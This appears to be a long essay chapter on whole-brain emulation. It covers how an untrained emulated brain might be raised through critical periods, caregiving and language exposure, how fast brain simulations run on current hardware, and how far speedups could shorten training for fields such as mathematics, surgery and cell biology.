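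Turing meant a program written by hand, and Proudfoot (2017) finds its modern descendants in robots built to point, smile and recognise a carer's face. Eliashberg, in *Concept of E-machine*, applies the same reasoning to models of the brain. He writes B(0) for the brain at the beginning of learning and B(t) for the brain at a later time t. He argues that because the genome encodes B(0), its description must be short, perhaps short enough to fit on a floppy disk. A description of B(t) after ten years or more might take terabytes, nearly all of it knowledge from the outside world. He concludes that brain modelling should mainly aim to reverse-engineer B(0).

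His figure of terabytes roughly matches the earlier estimates for an adult's synapses. The floppy disk looks too small, because the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which at two bits each take up some 775 megabytes, or more than 500 floppy disks. Much of the genome has no known function, so the part that matters for the brain is smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

The genome is a short description, but it is very hard to use because it doesn't list neurons and connections. Cells use it to make proteins, and a brain forms as billions of cells divide, move and connect inside a growing embryo. To get from the genome to B(0), modellers would have to simulate that process, which may well be harder than simulating the finished brain. Eliashberg's argument is strongest as advice to people who want to understand the brain, since someone who can copy B(t) from an adult scan doesn't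 need B(0).

### What the builders would have to supply

An adult scan comes from a person whose upbringing is already over. The builders of an untrained emulation would have to provide:

- an infant brain, with rules for how it grows and prunes its connections over some twenty years
- periods of heightened plasticity that come in the right order
- a body, possibly one that grows
- caregivers
- a language, and people who speak it

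The most direct source for an untrained brain would be a scan of an infant who had died. Engineers might instead take a failed adult scan that kept the brain's general design but lost its memories, and treat it as a newborn. That would probably work badly, because an adult brain without memories still differs from a child's. In 1997 Peter Huttenlocher and Arun Dabholkar published counts of synapses in human brains of different ages. In the part of the cortex that handles hearing, synapses were densest at about three months, and the pruning of extra synapses had finished by age 12. In part of the prefrontal cortex, density peaked after 15 months and pruning continued into mid-adolescence. A blank adult copy would start learning without these extra synapses, so engineers would have to add them back.

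An adult emulation might function for its first weeks without growth or pruning, but an infant emulation could not. No existing brain model fully includes either process.

The body may be the easiest requirement to meet. Infants need a great deal of practice with their bodies. Karen Adolph and colleagues reported in 2012 that toddlers aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. A physics program can easily simulate falls. An emulation could perhaps learn to walk in a body of fixed size and skip the adjustments that growing children make. Puberty would be harder to skip, because its hormones act on the brain as well as the body, and nobody knows what kind of adult would develop without them.

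### Experience that comes too late

A brain that misses some kinds of early experience can't fully make up for them later. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) distinguishes critical periods, when experience changes the cortex permanently, from sensitive periods, which last longer and have effects that can still be altered afterwards. For example, adults can learn a new language, but someone who never heard certain speech sounds in infancy permanently loses some ability to tell them apart.

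The classic evidence comes from Hubel and Wiesel's (1970) study of kittens, *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*. They sewed one eyelid shut at various ages and for various lengths of time, then recorded from cells in the visual cortex. Closing an eye in the first months of life sharply reduced the number of cells that responded to it. After at least a month of closure from birth, over 98% of the recorded cells did not respond to that eye, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that the kittens were very clumsy when they had to rely on the reopened eye.

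Kittens became susceptible suddenly, near the start of their fourth week. *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* reports that the effect stayed strong between the sixth and eighth weeks and disappeared after the third month, and that closing an adult cat's eye had no detectable effect. According to Movshon (1976), Wiesel and Hubel found little or no recovery after the susceptible period had ended, even when they forced cats to use the deprived eye. Colin Blakemore and Richard Van Sluyters got much better results by forcing kittens to use the deprived eye during the susceptible period.

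If both eyes stayed closed from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from competition, in which a working eye takes over cells from an idle one. In an emulated infant, a fault in one simulated eye could thus be worse than a fault in both. Engineers who noticed a fault in one eye would do better to pause the program than to let the infant continue with only the other eye working.

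The standard account of these experiments may be wrong about how the critical period starts. According to textbooks, vision hardly affects the cortex for about a week after the eyes open, and then the critical period begins. Gorzek and Trachtenberg think this apparent start is an artifact of measuring which eye drives a cell more strongly, which doesn't predict how well an animal sees depth. They think the cortex learns continuously from before the eyes open, and only the end of the period is distinct. They also reject the common view that maturing inhibitory cells start the period, and suggest that these cells instead make earlier changes permanent.

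If they are right, a modeller who followed the textbooks would have built in a switch that doesn't exist, even though this is the best-studied critical period in the best-studied part of the cortex. Much less is known about the critical periods for language or social behaviour. Errors in the early critical periods would also spread, because later-developing areas build on what the sensory areas have learned.

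If an emulation missed experience it needed during a critical period, its engineers could restore a copy saved before the period ended, though they would have to repeat everything since. They could also try to reopen the period, as experimenters have done in adult animals by transplanting young inhibitory cells. Keeping it open all the time would be risky, since Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that permanence in the sensory areas keeps perception consistent through life.

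Language seems to have its own critical period. In 2002 Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared people who had learned a new language after early childhood. Deaf people who had known some language in infancy, signed or spoken, learned the new one about as well as hearing people did. Deaf people with little early experience of any language did poorly. An emulation that spent its first years without language could therefore have trouble with any language it learned later, and so with a job like a lawyer's, which is done almost entirely in language.

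### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, researchers had noticed for decades that the later children left an orphanage, the lower their IQ tended to be. But families might have adopted the most able children first. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, removed this problem by assigning children at random. Its researchers studied 136 abandoned children, aged about 6 to 31 months, in six Romanian institutions, and assigned half of them to foster care. Foster care hardly existed in the city, so the researchers recruited and supported the foster families themselves. The fostered children were between 7 and 33 months old when they moved. The others received the usual care, which at first mostly meant the institution.

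Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, report the results at age 18:

| Group | Mean IQ at 18 |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 64.7 |
| Foster care | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 94.8 |

Foster care raised the IQ of children who had lived in institutions by 9 points, with a range of about 1 to 17 points after allowing for error. That closed less than a third of the gap between them and children who had never lived in an institution. An emulation that did no better than the fostered children would be unlikely to qualify as a lawyer.

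The 9-point difference is the most trustworthy figure, because children were assigned to foster families at random. It may understate the harm of institutions, since all but 13 of the children in usual care had also moved to families by age 18. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because the comparison children came from the community and may have had better nutrition and care before birth as well as better company afterwards.

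Children who entered foster care earlier tended to have higher IQ scores, by about 0.8 points per month, though this result was barely statistically significant. The age effect was clearer in recordings of brain activity. *Timing of Intervention Affects Brain Electrical Activity in Children Exposed to Severe Psychosocial Neglect* reports that, at age 8, children placed before their second birthday had more alpha activity, a brain rhythm associated with alertness, than those placed later. However, children placed later had also been deprived for longer, and *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* notes that such studies can't easily separate the effects of age and length of deprivation. The Bucharest study shows that early deprivation does lasting harm, but it is weaker evidence for a window that closes at a particular age.

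Humphreys and colleagues also examined why foster care helped. The quality of early caregiving accounted for 49% of its effect on IQ, and the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver accounted for 71%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Height, weight, head size, motor development and response to stress did not explain the effect. Better schools or food may also have contributed. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer analysis that found a similar pattern for everyday life skills, with caregiving again part of the explanation.

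The Bucharest children had food, shelter and other people around them, but the lack of a committed caregiver still seems to have harmed them greatly. A detailed virtual nursery would not replace such a caregiver. The evidence from these children doesn't show whether a caregiver who appeared only on a screen or as a simulated figure would be enough.

### How much language a child hears

Turing recognized that a pupil needs language, because a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys at most one bit of information with each reward or punishment. He pictured a child learning a poem by guessing each word and getting a blow for every mistake.

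A child hears a large but manageable amount of speech. In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published automated counts from more than 3,000 day-long recordings of American children under four. A typical child heard about 12,300 adult words a day, or 4.5 million a year and 22 million by the fifth birthday. For a 2023 competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, Alex Warstadt and colleagues used a range of 2 to 7 million words a year for what a child hears. Much of this speech is addressed to somebody else. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues found in 2019 that among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands, people spoke to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour, but those children still learn to talk.

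Speaking 22 million words at 150 words a minute takes about 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work, so supplying the words would not be the slow part. The speaker also has to be present at the right moments, such as when the child points at a dog.

Researchers have begun to train artificial networks on what one child saw and heard. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life. The network learned to match video frames with the words people were saying at the time. In a test with 22 common words, it picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored about 67%.

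This is good evidence that a small, patchy sample of a child's experience contains enough information to link some nouns to objects, without any built-in knowledge of language. It has little bearing on emulation. The network didn't have a brain's wiring or learning rules, it could go over the same recordings many times, and the test didn't involve grammar, conversation or words for things that can't be seen. The recordings also depended on a child's movements, which the network didn't control. An emulated infant that watched the same video would be like the passive kitten in Held and Hein's experiment, which was carried around and couldn't control where it went.

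Human infants learn language badly from recordings. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had nine-month-old American babies spend twelve sessions with a Mandarin speaker who read and played with them. Afterwards these babies could distinguish Mandarin sounds that babies who had heard only English could not. Babies who got the same material on video or audio learned nothing measurable. The screen may not have been the problem, because Sarah Roseberry and colleagues found in 2014 that two-year-olds learned new verbs over live video chat as well as in person, but not from a recording of somebody talking to another child. They needed an adult who responded to them. An emulated child might therefore learn from caregivers who could reach it only through a computer, provided that they answered at the right moment.

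### Whether an upbringing can be hurried

Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) argues that nothing can shorten an upbringing. It follows "digients", software creatures that grow from artificial genomes rather than brain scans and learn from the people who keep them. Ana, a former zookeeper who has raised one for years, fails to interest a company that wants superhuman software. She reflects that anyone who wants the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world must devote twenty years to producing it, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Chiang borrows the phrase from computer science, where a string of data is incompressible if no program shorter than the string can generate it.

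Chiang's story proves nothing about real minds, but its argument is serious and fits what Turing and Eliashberg expected. If most of what is in an adult brain came from experience of the world, a better design for the infant brain cannot supply it. Chiang may still overstate how much experience is needed. Much of childhood is repetitive, with thousands of nearly identical breakfasts, for example, and a person could probably become a lawyer without most of that repetition. But nobody knows which parts of childhood a mind can skip, and the children in Bucharest scored lower on IQ tests after missing experiences that few people would have expected to affect the results.

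Even if a mind needs the full twenty years of subjective time, the outside time depends on the speed-up factor, which the next section covers. In Chiang's story, the company that makes the digients runs them fast while they learn to see and move, so that a few months of infancy take about a week. It switches to real time once they are ready for language and social contact, because their human trainers can't go any faster. Real infants could not safely follow that schedule. The Bucharest children fell behind in those same early months, when they got too little attention from caregivers.

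In the novella, researchers also try leaving copies of educated digients alone at high speed with libraries and teaching software. Every group in the first trials forgets its lessons and goes feral. Real children have sometimes done better. From the late 1970s, deaf children who came together in new schools in Managua developed a full sign language that no adult had taught them, and each new intake of younger children made it richer. But these children went home to their families at night, so although they are evidence that children can supply one another with language, they don't show that children can do without adults.

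Caregivers who ran at the same speed as the child would remove the bottleneck. If everyone in a simulated household ran at k = 10, the child would get answers at a normal pace and grow up in about two outside years. With a human caregiver, a one-second pause would seem ten seconds long to the child. Ana similarly suggests that once there are enough mature digients to form a society, people can run the whole society fast. She doubts that this would produce the genius she promises the company.

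The first untrained emulation would still need someone to raise it. At k = 10, the caregivers would have to be adult emulations, and if builders had those, adult scans would already work and few people would need an untrained emulation. Software might raise it instead. In Chiang's fiction, most digients bred to learn from tutoring programs turn out so disturbed that their makers discard them. Nobody has tried to raise a human infant that way, and the Bucharest findings about attachment are a good reason not to assume it would work.

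That leaves ordinary people raising the child at ordinary speed. They could save some time by running only the child's sleep fast, as the digients' trainers do. If a child sleeps ten hours a day on average and the computer gets through those hours almost instantly, eighteen years of childhood would take about ten and a half, with caregivers working in shifts around the clock. The first generation could then raise a second at k = 10 in under two years. Builders would need that second generation only if they wanted new people, since they could copy a member of the first that turned out well.

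### The cost of failed upbringings

The first attempt would probably fail. Turing expected a series of child machines, each better than the last, but testing each design for a brain model would mean raising a child. If one attempt in five succeeded and failures became obvious after six subjective years, four children would fail, on average, before one succeeded. Raising them one after another at human speed would take 24 years before the successful child was started. Raising ten at once would avoid most of this delay, but about eight of them would fail.

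An emulation accurate enough to learn as a child does may also be able to suffer like one. In 2014 Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, proposed assuming that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. On that principle, no one should run an experiment that raises ten emulated children in the expectation that eight will be damaged. The Bucharest researchers could defend their trial because the children were already in institutions and the study kept none of them there, whereas the builders of an emulated child would have created both the child and its defects.

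This would slow the work even if the builders had no ethical concerns, because ethics boards, regulators and prospective caregivers might refuse to take part. Going back to a saved copy would not remove the ethical problem, because it would erase everything the emulation had experienced since the copy was made. In the novella, a company erases three days of its digients' lives because one of them has learned to swear, and they lose the memory of the first time they rolled down a hill. Restoring a six-year-old emulation to a copy saved at age two would erase four years.

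Builders could find many faults sooner and at less cost by raising emulated animals first. A kitten's critical period for vision ends at about three months, and a mouse is an adult at two months. Emulated animals would reveal errors in growth, pruning, vision and movement, and perhaps in attachment to a mother. Errors that affect only language or the long human adolescence would first appear in an emulated child.

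## How fast an emulation could learn

Most of the shortcuts for raising an emulated child depend on a computer that can run the child at ten times human speed. Nobody has yet shown a model with as many neurons as a human brain running at even human speed, and the models that run much faster than real time are tiny.

### Speeds measured so far

The Fudan model is the best-documented run at human scale, and the speed of 1/120 given earlier is its slowest. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that one second of brain activity took 118.8 seconds to compute when the average neuron fired about 30 times a second, but only 65 seconds when it fired about 7 times a second. These times put k between 0.008 and 0.015. The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and did not simulate learning in its synapses.

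An earlier run on an IBM supercomputer simulated 65 billion neurons firing about 8 times a second, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that it ran 388 times slower than real time. At a similar level of activity, the Fudan model was six times as fast and had three times as many synapses.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, doubled the number of synapses again, to 100 trillion, on a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine. The main part of the run took about 49 minutes, but they don't say how much brain activity it covered, so k can't be calculated from it. The synapses were also fixed, because Feng and colleagues thought the biological evidence was too weak to set rules for plasticity across a whole brain.

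Models much smaller than a whole brain already run faster than biological speed. A standard test for simulators is a model of the cortex under one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In October 2026, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues reported in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that they had run it at 22.7 times biological speed, slightly above the previous record of 20. They write that modellers hope to reach 100 times biological speed. Learning is one of the main reasons, since long-term changes in synapses take hours or days of brain time.

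A German chip called BrainScaleS-2 reaches 1,000 times biological speed. It contains small electrical circuits whose voltages rise and fall as a neuron's do, only faster, so it doesn't need to calculate those voltages. According to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), one chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses.

BrainScaleS-2 can also learn at that speed, because a processor on the chip can change the synapses as the network runs. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) describes a version of this learning that changes which neurons are connected. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) reproduces the tagging process that helps make new memories stable, though only for a single synapse. At 1,000 times biological speed, eight hours of that process would take 29 seconds.

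So fast hardware and slow forms of plasticity are compatible in principle, but the hardware would be hard to scale up. Matching 100 trillion synapses would take about 760 million of these chips. Each neuron circuit also accepts only 256 synapses, while a neuron in the square-millimetre model has 3,880 on average.

### Why faster arithmetic would not be enough

Conventional computers simulate neurons in short steps, often a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. In each step, the computer updates every neuron's voltage and records which neurons fired. It then sends this information to the processors that hold the target neurons, looks up the affected synapses and adds their effects. On the machine that Schöfmann and colleagues used, delivering the signals to the synapses took the largest share of the time, and updating the voltages, which is mostly arithmetic, took the smallest.

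A neuron's targets are scattered through memory, so an ordinary processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Schöfmann and colleagues reduced the wait by using chips made for machine learning, which put a small, fast memory beside each processor core. Each thread then had to update an average of only about 2.7 synapses per step. But the next step could not begin until every thread had finished, so the busiest thread determined how long each step took.

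The model ran at 22.7 times biological speed on four chips but at no more than 15.6 times on eight. The extra chips divided the work among more processors, but they also spread the neurons further apart, and the added communication took more time than the added processors saved.

Communication becomes even harder at higher speeds. The computer has 4.4 microseconds for each step at k = 22.7, and would have 0.1 microseconds at k = 1,000. A single hop on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds, so at k = 1,000 a message from another part of the machine would take more than ten steps to arrive.

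A signal in the brain takes several milliseconds to reach a distant region, which gives an emulation some time to deliver it. Feng and colleagues use that delay to send messages early and in batches. In their model, the average delay for these messages was about 76 steps. If each step is a tenth of a millisecond, that leaves 7.6 microseconds at k = 1,000, enough for several network hops. Neighbouring neurons, whose signals arrive almost at once, would have to share a chip.

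Better processors alone won't remove these limits. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the peak arithmetic speed of computers triples every two years, while the speed of reading memory grows by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of the links between chips by a factor of 1.4. At those rates, after ten years arithmetic would be 243 times faster, memory access about 10 times faster and the links about 5 times faster. An emulation limited by its links would therefore run only about 5 times faster.

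Learning increases the memory an emulation needs. Feng and colleagues saved space by not storing most details of the synapses. Their program regenerates each synapse identically from a random seed whenever it is needed. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original amount. The method works only because the synapses were random from the start and never change. A scanned brain has particular synapses, and a learning brain keeps changing them, so an emulation would have to store every one. At the 7 bytes per synapse that Schöfmann and colleagues used, 100 trillion synapses need 700 terabytes of fast memory, not counting the extra variables that learning rules require.

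Zanichelli and colleagues think that real-time emulation of a human brain "may be feasible in the not-too-distant future" on very large clusters. They base this on models that save much computation by updating a neuron or synapse mainly when a signal arrives. But their estimates leave out long-term plasticity, so an emulation that could learn would need more hardware, though how much more is unknown.

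### What running faster costs

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues that if engineers solve these problems, running an emulation faster would not raise the cost of each subjective hour. A brain does most of its work in parallel, so a computer could run an emulation twice as fast by spreading it over twice as much hardware. The owner would pay twice as much per outside hour but get twice as many subjective hours. Hanson expects this to hold until signals between the parts take too long, which he puts at roughly a million times human speed. He guesses that a typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed.

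If he is right, there is little reason to train an emulation slowly. Twenty years of study cost the same at k = 1,000 as at k = 1, and the owner gets a trained worker sooner.

Some figures from today's hardware give a sense of the amounts. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 nanojoules of energy for each signal delivered to a synapse. Take a brain with 100 trillion synapses whose neurons fire 3.2 times a second, the average in their model:

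energy per subjective second ≈ 100 trillion × 3.2 × 13 nanojoules ≈ 4.2 megajoules

The emulation would draw 4.2 megawatts at human speed and 4.2 gigawatts at k = 1,000, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. Twenty subjective years would use about 740 gigawatt-hours at either speed, which would cost $74 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The full cost would be higher because the measurement covers only the chips, and they were running very simple neurons with fixed synapses.

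Current machines don't follow Hanson's rule, though. Going from four chips to eight cut the speed by nearly a third, so each subjective hour needed about 2.9 times as much hardware time. Hanson's argument concerns mature hardware built for emulation, and a model this small may have too little work to share among eight chips. But his argument assumes that engineers will overcome the communication problem that now limits the fastest simulations.

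### How quickly a person can take things in

A faster computer speeds up everything an emulation does, including learning, but doesn't reduce the subjective time that learning takes. If the original person needed a month to learn a subject, the emulation also needs a month of subjective time.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how fast people process information in a range of activities, based on how many different outcomes a person could have chosen between in a given time. A choice between two equally likely outcomes counts as one bit. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits a second.

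Other activities gave similar results:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

The memory figures come from world-class competitors, so most people would score lower. The rate for reading is well above 10 bits a second, so 10 is best treated as a rough average. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times that average.

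At 10 bits a second, with 16 waking hours (57,600 seconds) a day, the total for twenty years is:

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 20 ≈ 4.2 billion bits ≈ 0.5 gigabytes

That would fit on a cheap memory stick. The strengths of the brain's synapses, estimated earlier at 59 terabytes, would take up over 100,000 times as much space.

People also forget most of what they take in. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much they keep. He used experiments in which people studied text, pictures or other material and later took tests sensitive enough to detect faint memories. They seemed to retain about one or two bits for each second of study. Using several methods, he estimated that an adult retains around a billion bits of learned information in total, or 125 megabytes. At two bits a second, twenty years of waking life would come to about 105 megabytes, so his figures are roughly consistent.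 Landauer suggested that the brain's much larger physical capacity might let people retrieve and combine facts so flexibly.

### What half a gigabyte leaves out

The estimate measures how much a person's choices could have varied. It doesn't cover how the brain stores what it learns or how anyone could write that into synapses, so it isn't evidence that an education is a small file that someone could load into an untrained emulation.

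It also treats all bits as equal. A champion who memorises a shuffled pack of cards takes in 226 bits in 13 seconds but learns nothing useful. A student may need weeks to understand a legal principle that fits in one sentence. The length of the sentence doesn't measure the work of connecting the principle to other knowledge and learning when it applies, which takes most of the student's time.

The figure also covers only some kinds of behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the result of a task. Typing the letter "a" a little harder than usual doesn't add to the rate, because the result is still an "a". The measurements come from people using their own bodies and a fixed set of tools, so they don't show how fast a brain with other connections to the world could work.

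*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises a stronger objection from Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. They accept that deliberate thinking may be this slow, but argue that the unconscious control of movement is faster. They say it engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information a person handles. If so, half a gigabyte might be a fair estimate of what a lawyer has consciously taken in, but far too low for a surgeon's manual skills.

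Zheng and Meister consider unconscious learning but think it adds very little. Their example is a kitten raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapts to seeing a narrower range of angles. Narrowing the range from 180 degrees to about 40 takes only two bits. The brain doesn't have to learn this separately for each part of the visual field, because the statistics of scenes are much the same across it. This is a good argument about vision, but it is hard to see how it would apply to the particular movements that a surgeon practises for years.

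### Reading, spacing and sleep

Direct measurements of how fast people study are more useful than estimates in bits for planning an emulation's education. In 2019 Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies of reading and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 100,000-word textbook takes about seven subjective hours. At k = 1,000, this is 25 seconds of outside time. Reading 300 such books would take a little over two hours of outside time, but the emulation would experience 2,100 hours of reading.

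An emulation would also have to review what it had studied. In 2008 Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them later. For a test about a year after the review, the best gap was around three weeks. People who reviewed the facts too soon remembered less, although they had spent the same time studying.

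For an emulation, those three weeks are subjective time, because the processes that strengthen and weaken its memories run inside the computer. At k = 1,000, they take 30 minutes of real time. Switching the emulation off between lessons wouldn't give the same benefit, since nothing changes in a paused brain. But the emulation could study another subject during the gap, as students do.

Sleep also speeds up with k. At k = 1,000, eight hours of sleep take 29 seconds, so the emulation would lose little time by sleeping, and keeping it awake could impair its learning. In 2007 Seung-Schik Yoo and colleagues kept people awake for a night before showing them pictures. Two days later, after catching up on sleep, these people recognised fewer of the pictures than people who had slept normally before seeing them.

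Even well-rested people can't practise all day. In 1993 Anders Ericsson and colleagues found that the best student violinists at a Berlin academy practised alone for about three and a half hours a day, and they estimated that people could sustain at most about four hours a day over long periods. An emulation would probably have the same limit. 10,000 hours of intense practice would therefore take it 2,500 subjective days, or almost seven years.

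### Outside time and Amdahl's law

All of this can go faster on a faster computer, but time spent with living people or physical objects can't. Let S be the subjective hours that a computer can speed up, including study, simulated practice and sleep. Let E be the hours that the outside world fixes, such as those spent with a patient. The outside time needed for training, T, is then:

T = E + S ÷ k

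The formula assumes that the emulation can change speed, running at k times human speed when it studies and slowing to human speed for everything in E. If it stayed at k = 1,000 during a one-hour meeting, the meeting would seem to it to last almost six weeks.

Twenty years of pure study, sleep included, has E = 0. At k = 1,000, it takes:

T = 20 years ÷ 1,000 ≈ 7.3 days

Suppose a training course takes 10,000 hours, and 1,000 of those hours are spent on things in the outside world that can't be sped up. A computer that runs the brain 1,000 times as fast cuts the other 9,000 hours to 9, so T = 1,000 + 9 = 1,009 hours. The whole course is shortened by a factor of less than ten.

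Raising k further hardly helps:

| k | Outside hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If f is the fixed fraction of the work, E ÷ (E + S), the gain is:

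gain = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ k)

As the speedup k grows, the gain approaches but never exceeds 1 ÷ f, where f is the fixed share of the hours. If a tenth of the hours are fixed, the limit is ten. To do better, the trainers have to reduce E, the number of fixed hours. Moving 500 of those hours into a good simulator would shorten the course to about 510 hours, while a computer a thousand times faster than their current one would save only nine hours.

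The table counts only hours of training, but the emulation's advantage is larger in calendar time. At four hours a day, a person would need 2,500 days for the same course. An emulation could do four hours with real patients, then rest for twenty subjective hours in 72 seconds before doing four more. Including rest, it would finish in about 1,060 hours, or 44 days, about 57 times faster than the person. This assumes that patients and teachers are available around the clock. If they worked only eight hours a day, the 1,000 fixed hours alone would take 125 days.

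### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made the best-known argument that the outside world limits how fast a mind can learn, however fast it thinks. He was writing about superhuman AI, but his argument applies just as well to a fast emulation. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone "thinkism". He replies that no amount of thinking will reveal how a cell ages. That takes experiments, which last days, months or years in living things because cell processes can't be sped up. Physicists, however clever, would learn nothing new about particles without building a collider. He concludes that not much will happen on the day after a superhuman AI appears.

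In the formula's terms, Kelly argues that E is large and that k does not reduce it. He is right that k does not reduce E, so T can never fall below E. But how much that matters depends on E's share of the work, which he does not estimate. If fixed hours make up half of a project, running faster can at most double the pace. If they make up a hundredth, it can multiply the pace by nearly a hundred.

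Kelly's examples are also about discovery, whereas most education is about learning what others have discovered. A biology student can read in twenty minutes about an experiment that took two years. The student needs some time in the lab to learn the methods and see how experiments go wrong, but doesn't need to repeat all the subject's past experiments. Kelly's objection is therefore much stronger against a fast emulation that does research than against one that is still being educated.

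One reply to Kelly is that scientists can replace experiments with simulations, which moves hours from E to S. Kelly anticipates this. He grants that simulated cells could run fast, but says researchers would still have to test the simulations against real cells, which would run no faster than they do now.

The history of protein folding supports both sides. As an example of wishful thinking, Kelly quotes a scenario in which an AI needs only hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, taking hours or less where a laboratory could take months. So he was too pessimistic about that step. But the program had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years. It greatly reduced E for later researchers because earlier ones had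 already made those measurements. Biologists have no comparable collection of data on how a whole cell ages.

Another reply is that laboratories can do many experiments at once, which helps when the experiments don't depend on one another. With enough equipment, week-long tests of a hundred drugs take one week in total. But if each test depends on the result of the one before, they take a hundred weeks, whatever the budget. Only the longest chain of dependent experiments therefore counts towards E. Faster thinking can shorten that chain a little, because a researcher with months of subjective time between results can plan each experiment more carefully and may need fewer of them.

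Parallel work helps a learner less than it helps a laboratory. One emulation can wait for a hundred cell cultures at the same time, but it can't attend a hundred operations at once and remember them all. If a hundred copies of it attended one operation each, each copy would remember only the one it attended.

Fast colleagues would remove more of the delay, though the first emulations would have only human ones. A teacher who runs at the emulation's speed, like a fast caregiver, moves their conversations from E to S. But a faster teacher doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. Kelly's claim that people set the pace will therefore probably become less true as emulations multiply, while his claim about experiments should hold for much longer.

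### Mathematics, surgery and cell biology

A mathematician could gain the most from speed, since the work needs little beyond books, other mathematicians and time to think. Suppose training takes 10,000 hours, of which 100 are conversations with a human supervisor. At k = 1,000:

T = 100 + 9,900 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 110 hours

That is about a 91-fold gain. With a supervisor who runs at the same speed, it would take ten hours. Ordinary computers would not speed up with the emulation, however. A calculation that takes a minute would last almost 17 subjective hours, so mathematicians who depend on heavy computation would gain less than those who work with pencil and paper.

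Surgery has a larger fixed part. The American Board of Surgery requires trainees in general surgery to take part in at least 850 operations over five years. If an operation lasts two hours, that is 1,700 hours that no computer can shorten. Five years of 60-hour weeks come to about 15,000 hours, so at k = 1,000:

T = 1,700 + 13,300 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1,713 hours

The gain is just under ninefold. If simulators could replace half of the operations, it would double to about 17-fold. Trials of simulator training make some replacement plausible, but they don't show that simulators could replace half. Surgeons also learn from how patients recover, which takes weeks. A trainee can operate on other patients in the meantime, but would still have to wait to learn from the last operations.

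Cell biology is closest to what Kelly had in mind. Many human cells in a dish divide about once a day, and a mouse needs about ten weeks to go from conception to breeding age. Suppose a young researcher spends five years on a project with ten two-month experiments, each of which depends on the one before. The experiments take 20 months in total, so E is 20 months. The other 40 months go into reading, planning and analysis, which a computer could speed up if the laboratory's software kept pace. The project would take 24 months at k = 10 and just over 20 months at k = 1,000, about a third of the original time. If better planning reduced the chain to six experiments, the project would take about a year at k = 1,000.

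The emulation would spend most of that year waiting. If it kept running at k = 1,000 during a single two-month experiment, it would live through 167 subjective years, so its owner would have to pause it, slow it down or find it a great deal of other work.

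## Specialist education and the copying of trained emulations

A firm that needs a thousand surgeons could train one emulation and copy it instead of training a thousand. Copying is the optimists' main answer to the cost of education. How much it saves depends on how long expertise takes to acquire and how much each copy still has to learn for itself.

### How long expertise takes

In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody had become a chess grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense preparation. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) gives similar figures for other fields. Composers wrote their first outstanding piece about 20 years after they began to study music. On average, famous nineteenth-century scientists first published at 25 and produced their greatest work at 35.

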